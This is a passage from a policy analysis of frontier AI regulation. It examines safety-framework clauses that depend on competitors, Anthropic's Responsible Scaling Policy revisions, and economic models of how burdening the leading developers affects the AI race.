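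New York's amendments of March 2026 had a similarly mixed effect. Legislators dropped the clause on distilled models, and they replaced the requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million in compute with California's wording. Without the distillation clause, a follower that copies a leader's model with little compute is exempt, which hurts the leader. But leaders also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which benefit too, so one can't tell from the effects who lobbied for the change.

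In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that companies act strategically when governments write AI rules and sometimes try to capture them. The usual reply, that leading developers have supported rules that bind themselves, doesn't answer this charge on its own. Salop and Scheffman allow for companies that seek costly regulation of their competitors and even of themselves, and Whirlpool had to meet the stricter refrigerator standards it lobbied for.

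The details of SB 53 are better evidence against the charge. A company trying to keep out small competitors would want the law to cover them, but its heaviest duties don't apply to them. The competitors it burdens are other large companies, which can easily afford disclosure. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, a leader could gain very little from such a law, and Amano and Ohashi's simulations suggest it might gain nothing. The $100 million revenue threshold that Anthropic gave as an example would have covered smaller companies, but Anthropic invited startups to comment.

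Support for SB 53 is still weak evidence of public spirit, because the law mostly requires large developers to publish things that several of them already produced. A leader that wanted to disadvantage its competitors would support a duty it already met, and so would one that sincerely thought its own practice should be universal. The two would differ over a duty they did not yet meet, or a definition that covered their own cheaper and distilled models. A leader that asked for either would be accepting a burden that its competitors might handle more easily.

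## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. Several developers make those safeguards depend on what competitors' models can do, or on how well competitors protect those models. These clauses are relative triggers with an added weakness, because the company they bind also decides when they apply.

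### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this approach generally sensible. A company can often tell whether its model would help an attacker more than the alternatives would, even though nobody can reliably estimate the absolute risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

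The result depends on which alternative the company chooses. Suppose an amateur who tries to make a certain pathogen has a 1 percent chance of succeeding without AI, and the company's new model would raise that to 10 percent.

| Baseline | Chance of success under the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 9 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| The company's previous model | 7% | 3 points |
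| A competitor's current model | 9% | 1 point |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, distinguish pre-AI baselines from post-AI baselines, which include models already in use. A pre-AI baseline works like a fixed trigger, while a post-AI baseline moves with the industry. If the amateur's chance next year is 20 percent with the competitor's model and 21 percent with the company's, the company's model still adds only one percentage point over the competitor's, but it adds 20 points over a world without AI, up from nine.

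Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but usually to set a minimum safety standard for the new ones. A common principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they offer is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk. Those laboratories, however, work under strict official oversight.

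### The clauses in force in October 2025

Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. Because of that last condition, two companies with the same clause can't drive each other's safeguards down. They could lower their safeguards only in response to a third,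 less careful company, and they would have to stay more protective than that company.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that statement in September but kept a narrower version, under which it could lower the protection of a model's weights if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security.

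Meta's threshold itself includes a comparison with other models, because a Meta model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, the definition can never cover two equally capable models at once, since an attacker refused by one could use the other. Meta would then have none of the duties that apply to critical models when its model only caught up with a competitor's. A Meta model that was ahead would lose its critical status once a follower matched it, which would take the best followers roughly four to eight months. Williams and colleagues note, though, that Meta does not make clear how it applies the definition in practice.

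Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other models. Under clauses like these, one developer's release of an open-weight model can permanently relax several other developers' duties.

### Why a company can rarely prove its case

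A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, a company may spend a lot on safeguards that protect nobody and lose customers to the competitor that has none. To rely on this argument, a company has to establish three things, but Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how it would do so.

A company that weakens its safeguards in response to a competitor must show that the competitor's model has crossed the relevant threshold. Companies find this difficult even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have only press releases and test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. Overestimating the competitor's model is the dangerous mistake, because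 it seems to justify weaker safeguards.

Better access for outside evaluators has not solved this problem for competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave those developers unable to check how capable Anthropic's systems are.

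The company must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and tests of a finished model may not reveal measures that its developer took before release. Developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a company that looks only for its own may wrongly conclude that its competitor has nothing equivalent.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. For deliberate misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and 60 of them know about a competitor's unguarded model and can get it to run. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards, the other 40 can get help too, which raises the number of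 people with dangerous help by two-thirds even though the company's model is no more capable than the competitor's.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, the damage grows with the number of users, whatever competitors do. For loss of control, if two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is almost 2 percent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might interact and make matters worse.

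A company that is 80 percent sure of each of the three claims should be only 51 percent sure that all three are true, if its errors are independent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a company that would save money by weakening its safeguards has a reason to err in the same direction on all three.

The law may discourage some companies from using the clauses. A developer that identifies a risk, adds a safeguard and later removes it would struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to one in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

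### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer prompts many others to weaken their safeguards, from a gradual "boiling frog" effect. The gradual effect can happen even if no one misjudges a competitor.

Suppose the total risk from all AI models stands at 100 and there are ten developers. Every month, each in turn accepts a change that raises the latest total by 1 percent. After one month the total is

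100 × 1.01^10 ≈ 110.5

and after a year it is

100 × 1.01^120 ≈ 330

Risk has more than tripled, even though no developer has approved an increase of more than 1 percent over the level at the time. The result depends heavily on what the 1 percent is measured against.

| What each of the ten developers accepts | Total after 1 month | Total after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the latest total, every month | 110.5 | 330 |
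| 1% of the total at the start of each month, every month | 110 | 314 |
| 1% of the original total, every month | 110 | 220 |
| 1% of its own risk, every month (all ten start equal) | 101 | 113 |
| 1% of the original total, once only | 110 | 110 |

Most of the alarming growth comes from assuming that each developer raises the whole industry's risk by 1 percent a month. A developer that accounts for a tenth of the total would have to raise its own risk by 10 percent in the first month to do that, and its staff might notice. If each developer raises only its own risk by 1 percent a month, the total grows by 13 percent in a year.

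The original example also assumes frequent decisions, with each developer making one a month. If the ten developers each made such a change only twice a year, the total would reach 122 after a year. If six developers made one every month, it would reach about 205. Defences may also improve during that time, but they would have to reduce total risk by about 9.5 percent every month to cancel the growth in the original example.

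If attackers always used the riskiest existing model, a company that only matched that model's risk would not cause this growth. But errors in judging competitors can cause it. Suppose a company overestimates the riskiest model's risk by 1 percent and sets its own safeguards accordingly. Its own model is then the riskiest, and if the next company makes the same mistake, risk compounds as in the top row of the table.

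No developer can measure a 1 percent change in catastrophic risk. The clauses instead used words such as "small" and "meaningfully", which make a long series of increases even harder to notice. The limit in the bottom row of the table avoids the problem because it applies to the sum of all increases from a fixed baseline, which even a strict-looking limit on each increase doesn't do.

### Comparison with other models under the European code

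The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details developers' duties under the AI Act. Commitment 5 covers safety, which concerns a model's behaviour and use, and Commitment 6 covers security, which concerns protecting the model from theft. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as allowing a developer to assess security risk relative to open models, but they find it less clear whether a developer may make a similar comparison for safety.

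The distinction makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model's weights when an equally capable model is free to download. The developer can therefore spend less on guarding them. But the open model doesn't make a popular chatbot's medical advice any less harmful, and it doesn't help attackers who don't know it exists.

The security comparison still works as a relative trigger. If open models keep their current lag, a closed model may need its full protection for less than a year. That may be acceptable as protection against theft, provided the open model is as capable in every dangerous field, but Kimi K3's results showed that an open model can lead in one skill and be far behind in another.

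### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

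Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with more modest safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. It also turned some future safeguards, including security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

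Anthropic's reason for tying its safety policy to what rivals do is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on leading models and to influence policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

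Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the move away from implied promises to pause as its biggest change. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and argued that the highest level of security on the scale Anthropic uses is not currently possible. Karnofsky also didn't expect sufficient regulation. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for it harder than Anthropic had.

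Williams and Freund also argue that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They warn that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. They think Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level. On balance, however, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

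### Which duties depend on competitors

Some duties in version 3.4 apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Once AI is greatly accelerating research, the company also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems.

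Appendix A lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate.

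| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
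| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it leads can expire because of the delay itself. Suppose a competitor is x months from having a highly capable model, and "soon" means within y months. Anthropic must delay only while x is greater than y. If the competitor keeps working, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so the longest required delay is x − y. If the lead is six months and "soon" means within three, Anthropic must delay for at most three months. If the lead is three months or less, it never has to delay. Anthropic has not defined "soon" or "significant lead", so it can choose y after it knows x.

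Leads of six months seem rare. As Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote in November that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Fast followers, including those that copy Anthropic's models, can therefore free Anthropic from this duty by catching up.

The commitment that applies when competitors are safe is fragile for a different reason. It requires strong evidence that every competitor is safe, so a single careless or secretive one is enough to remove the duty. If each of four relevant competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

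Anthropic worries most about a case between these, in which several developers are close together and at least one is unsafe. Appendix A doesn't require a delay in that case. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this is only a statement of intention.

Under Version 3.4, if Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and defends its decision to continue partly on the ground that others pose the risk anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument about others plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. This procedure makes it harder to make a series of small increases quietly, although Anthropic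 still judges what its competitors are doing.

### Whether the old thresholds discouraged honesty

Anthropic also rewrote its policy because of what Williams and Freund describe as a perverse incentive. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could commit the company to very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. A fixed trigger creates the same incentive when the developer that would have to add the safeguards or pause also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold.

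The record from early 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research.

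Anthropic has since declared the higher threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though with some uncertainty. It declared the threshold met the next day, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected progress as well as on what its current models can do.

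METR, which saw confidential data, had found the decision a close one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. With a margin that small, the drawbacks of declaring the threshold crossed could easily influence the decision.

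The later declaration therefore gives some support to the case for making it easier for companies to admit they have reached a threshold. However, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong legal reason to disclose this, and its research may actually have accelerated between July and November.

The declaration may meet half of the condition for the leader's commitment, if the models Anthropic expects are imminent. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Neither of the commitments that require a delay is likely to apply, because American companies are so closely matched and much of the evidence is secret. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still evaluating the implications.

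Anthropic has slowed down anyway. According to Lotz, it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Since April, its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause when no commitment requires it to. These decisions count against the view that a company with competitor clauses will always do the minimum. But Anthropic can reverse them at any time, so competitors can't rely on them when planning their own safeguards.

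One of the new measures is itself a relative trigger. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, the wait will not apply to a model that only matches a competitor's.

### Weakening safeguards to match rivals, or strengthening them

A company's safety policy may let it lower its safeguards to a competitor's level, or commit it to matching a competitor's better safeguards. Both provisions tie the company's duties to what competitors do, but the first depends on weaker competitors and the second on stronger ones. Suppose four developers' safeguards rate 10, 8, 6 and 4 on some scale of protection. The industry can end at 4 if all four may fall to the weakest level, or at 10 if all four promise to match the strongest. Under OpenAI's version of the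 clause allowing lower safeguards, the three stronger developers would have to stop just above 4.

The promise to match is the weaker of the two in practice because it has more conditions. Under Appendix A, it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that the other safeguard is much better and can adopt it at comparable cost. If the developer at 10 relies on expensive security that the others can't copy cheaply, the others don't have to match it. The developer may also hide how its safeguards work to keep its advantage, as it might under a legal standard. But a competitor that wants to burden Anthropic has a reason to publish those details, which is a voluntary version of raising rivals' costs.

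Amodei thinks other rewards can overcome this reluctance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

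Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but does not think it justifies the harm. Anthropic encourages competitors to build more powerful AI faster as well as to adopt its safeguards, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best current safeguards are badly inadequate. A company could also set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest against a policy that requires restraint only when the company is leading, because the company must then get ahead of its rivals before it has any obligation to delay.

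The history of the frameworks suggests that companies imitate each other both in adopting safety commitments and in loosening them. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023 and others followed with similar ones, which supports Amodei's account. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception that applies when competitors are careless. By the end of April 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added comparisons with competitors to their existing frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had included them in their first. These companies may have reached the idea independently, since they faced the same competition, but Anthropic's framework, the leading example of a careful policy, had the exception before theirs did.

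## What burdening only the leaders does to the race

A rule that burdens the leaders and exempts everyone far enough behind may slow the leaders, which would give safety researchers and defenders more time. It may also let the exempt followers close part of the gap, which would put the leaders under more pressure. Economists and game theorists have modelled both effects, but none of them appears to have modelled a rule whose threshold moves with the leader, so applying their results to such a rule takes some inference.

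### A slower frontier and a shorter lead

How fast the gap closes depends on where the followers' progress comes from. Suppose the duties slow the leader by 10 percent, and an exempt follower has been moving at the leader's old pace. If the follower does all its own research, it keeps its speed and each month gains a tenth of a month of progress, measured at that pace. If it gets half its progress by copying the leader, it slows by 5 percent and gains half as much. If it copies everything, it slows as much as the leader does and the gap stays the same.

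| Share of progress from copying | Time to reach the line | Time for a follower that never has duties to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 90 months |
| Half | 60 months | 180 months |
| All | Never | Never |

Once a follower reaches the line, it takes on the same duties and stops gaining on the leaders. A relative trigger therefore limits how much of their lead the leaders can lose to companies in the same jurisdiction, but not to foreign ones. If the duties slowed the leader by 25 percent, the times in the first row would fall to 12 and 36 months.

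Some duties have less effect on the gap. A leader that must wait a month before each release, but trains its next model in the meantime, loses one month in total. Other duties may widen the gap. Better protection of weights and stricter checks on customers' accounts make copying harder, so they could slow the leader less than they slow a follower that relies on copying.

### How a smaller lead can reduce safety

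*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why a smaller lead could be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

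Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and assume both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the second team behind, which is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the leader's lead. With e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 percent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70 percent. So a burden that cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 without itself improving safety would add 30 percentage points to the risk.

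The number of teams and what they know also matter. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the best two are usually closer together. Their average gap here is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. So the model implies more risk if exemptions let more companies compete for first place. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

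Knowing where rivals stand usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. A relative trigger could spread this knowledge, since companies subject to it need to know roughly where the leader is.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but one can add a minimum level of safety to their model. The next table shows the winner's level of safety with such a minimum, for two teams with e = 1 and a lead of 0.3. Where the follower has to stay just below a figure, the table rounds up to it.

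| Minimum safety | Minimum binds only the leader | Minimum binds both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 (leader wins) | 0.3 (leader wins) |
| 0.5 | 0.2 (follower wins) | 0.8 (leader wins) |
| 0.6 | 0.3 (follower wins) | 0.9 (leader wins) |
| 0.9 | 0.6 (follower wins) | 1.0 (leader wins) |

Requiring a moderate minimum of precautions from the leader alone makes the outcome worse, because the exempt follower wins by taking fewer. A strict minimum improves the outcome even though the follower still wins, because it slows the leader so much that the follower can take many precautions and still finish first. This assumes that the follower knows how to make its AI as safe as the leader could. Binding both teams is better in every row, because the follower can no longer threaten to drop its precautions.

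A relative trigger usually covers several companies near the front, so the last column describes the race among them. The danger is that the best exempt follower may undercut a covered leader. In the model, it has no reason to do so if it is at least e times the minimum behind. Stricter duties therefore require the line between covered and exempt companies to be further back.

The model is very simple. The teams choose once, only the winner can cause a disaster, and time has no value, so the model can't show any benefit from slower progress at the frontier.

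### What slowing one developer achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that benefit. Three equal developers work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, starting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering. Slower research gives them time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

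N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Gan sets N, the number of developers, at 3; r, the monthly discount rate, at 0.25 percent; κ, how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the market, at 7.5 percent; and π, the prize's share of the industry's value, at 0.5. These values give about 8.3 percent. If the developers chose one common speed, they would accept the delay for 0.25 percent, because none would lose ground to the others.

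Gan then makes one developer spend less of its compute on research and lets the others respond.

| Share of compute spent on research | Risk if one developer is limited to it | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Slowing one developer achieves 27 to 30 percent of what a common rule would. The 75 percent is a scenario figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the columns is more useful than the absolute values. The developers in Gan's model also start even and don't copy one another. A relative trigger that covered two of the three would presumably do better than one that covered only the first.

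In the last row, the unrestrained developers slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent. But when one of three developers restrains itself slightly, the others slow down only if winning is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or not. If winning is worth less than that, they speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic about rivals' responses in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). They study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If one company credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A legal duty is more credible than a promise, which supports regulating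 the leader. But a rule that tracks the leading models stops applying to a developer that falls far enough behind, so competitors may expect its caution to be temporary.

In the same model, simply taking money from the leaders can increase the danger. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical value. When there are few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company can afford more safety work. An expensive duty that doesn't itself improve safety could therefore do harm in a small field, though it might reduce the danger in a crowded one.

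Gan's results also suggest that rewarding followers has two opposite effects on risk. If followers catch up quickly, an early lead is worth less, and the leader has less reason to hurry. Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk from 75 to 49 percent. But followers that become serious contenders join the race, and going from three developers to four raises the risk to 81 percent. Exemptions for companies that copy the leader and compete on price should mostly lower the risk, while exemptions that help a company build the next frontier model should raise it.

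Companies may also delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition*. Exempting followers would give companies more reason to wait. This could prevent hasty releases, but it would also leave fewer companies willing to go first with models that might be useful.

### When regulating a race helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with a simple regulator. Developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. A careful developer pays for its precautions, while a careless one works v times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. At each step, the regulator catches a careless developer with some probability and takes away its reward for that step. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

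When the prize is close, the effect of regulation depends on p, the chance that a developer that never takes precautions suffers a disaster:

| Condition | With v = 1.5 | What developers do unregulated | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p > 1 − 1/(3v) | Above 78% | Take precautions | None |
| p between the two limits | 33% to 78% | Cut corners, though all would gain from care | Helps |
| p < 1 − 1/v | Below 33% | Cut corners and gain from it | May do harm |

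When the prize is distant, careful strategies do better without a regulator, and some rules would discourage risks worth taking. These results concern only the developers' own gains and losses, so regulation would be worthwhile at a lower p if a disaster also hurt the public.

In Han and colleagues' model, the same rules apply to every developer. A rule that inspected only the leader would leave an exempt follower its full speed advantage, so it would help least in the middle row, where regulation matters most. Some developers in the model start out careful but become careless if their opponent is, so one exempt follower could change how the others behave.

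One model treats developers differently, although it separates them by their place in the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a general-purpose developer and specialists that adapt its model. A weak minimum safety standard for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe, because the general-purpose developer does less and leaves the specialists to make up the difference. In a numerical example, a standard for the general-purpose developer alone slightly improved safety in all three specialist fields, and standards for both worked best. This supports starting with the leaders if followers build directly on their models. The result is less relevant to distillation, since a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

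### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

People who worry about burdening the leaders often argue that a secure lead helps safety. A developer with no close rival can stop to test a model or fix a fault without losing its position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large enough lead makes the winner completely safe. In Gan's formula, a month's delay must reduce the hazard by at least 8.3 percent to be justified, but by only 0.25 percent when there is a single developer and therefore no contest.

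*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes how a leader might use its advantage. In the paper's model, two companies continuously choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research. In the pacing strategy, the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. If the two companies are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause, so a follower that catches up does not necessarily restart the race.

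Whether companies follow this strategy depends on the risk of catastrophe. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, either pacing or racing can happen, and when it is low, only racing is an equilibrium. Leaders that think catastrophe is unlikely would therefore not use their lead to pause, even if the rest of society wanted them to.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives another reason for doubt. In that paper, even a monopolist keeps developing until the hazard rate reaches the rate at which further progress raises its profits. For example, it continues if another month of progress adds 3 percent to its profits and a 1 percent chance of disaster. It considers only its own losses, though a disaster could harm everyone else far more.

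The two papers also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. When companies can respond to each other over time, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. The present race seems closer to this situation than to a one-time choice. A regulator that measures the leader's progress to set the line could therefore make restraint easier.

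The behavioural evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but increased their chance of a setback. An opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled a participant's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round. After two safe choices, each step ahead reduced those odds by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Participants who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, less safe when ahead. These analyses were exploratory, and the study's preregistered hypotheses failed.

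Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that closing the gap would make followers safer and leaders less safe. But its participants were not running companies, and their choices endangered only themselves.

The effect on the race depends largely on what the duties are. A leader might be six months ahead and face a rule that delays it by two months. It might be a company that would voluntarily spend three months on safety and insist on keeping the other three as its lead, or one that would spend no time on safety voluntarily.

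| Leader's own plan | Safety work with no rule | If the duties are useful safety work | If the duties are paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend three months on safety | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Spend nothing on safety | 0 | 2 months | 0 |

Useful duties take no extra time from a careful leader, which would have done the work anyway, and they make a careless leader do some of it. Paperwork only uses up the careful leader's time. The value of a safety lead is therefore a good argument against wasteful duties, but a poor one against requiring the tests that responsible leaders say they would run with that time.

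Rivals could also give a leader more time by standing aside. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The promise would apply only if OpenAI decided that a rival met that description, and competition law might discourage companies from agreeing on a joint pause. The frontier companies are now too close together for any of them to have a secure lead.

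### Followers beyond the regulator's reach

Every leader that an American rule covers also competes with companies the rule can't easily bind. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a report by House committee chairs published by the House Select Committee on China, examines why American businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models. The report came from an investigation that began in April 2026, and it looks at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

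The House Homeland Security Committee attributes this adoption to low prices, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise the models, and finds that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. It says Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Relaxing the duties on leading American developers would do little to close a large price gap, because heavy duties costing $90 million would be less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion. A long mandatory delay could matter more, because customers might switch while they waited.

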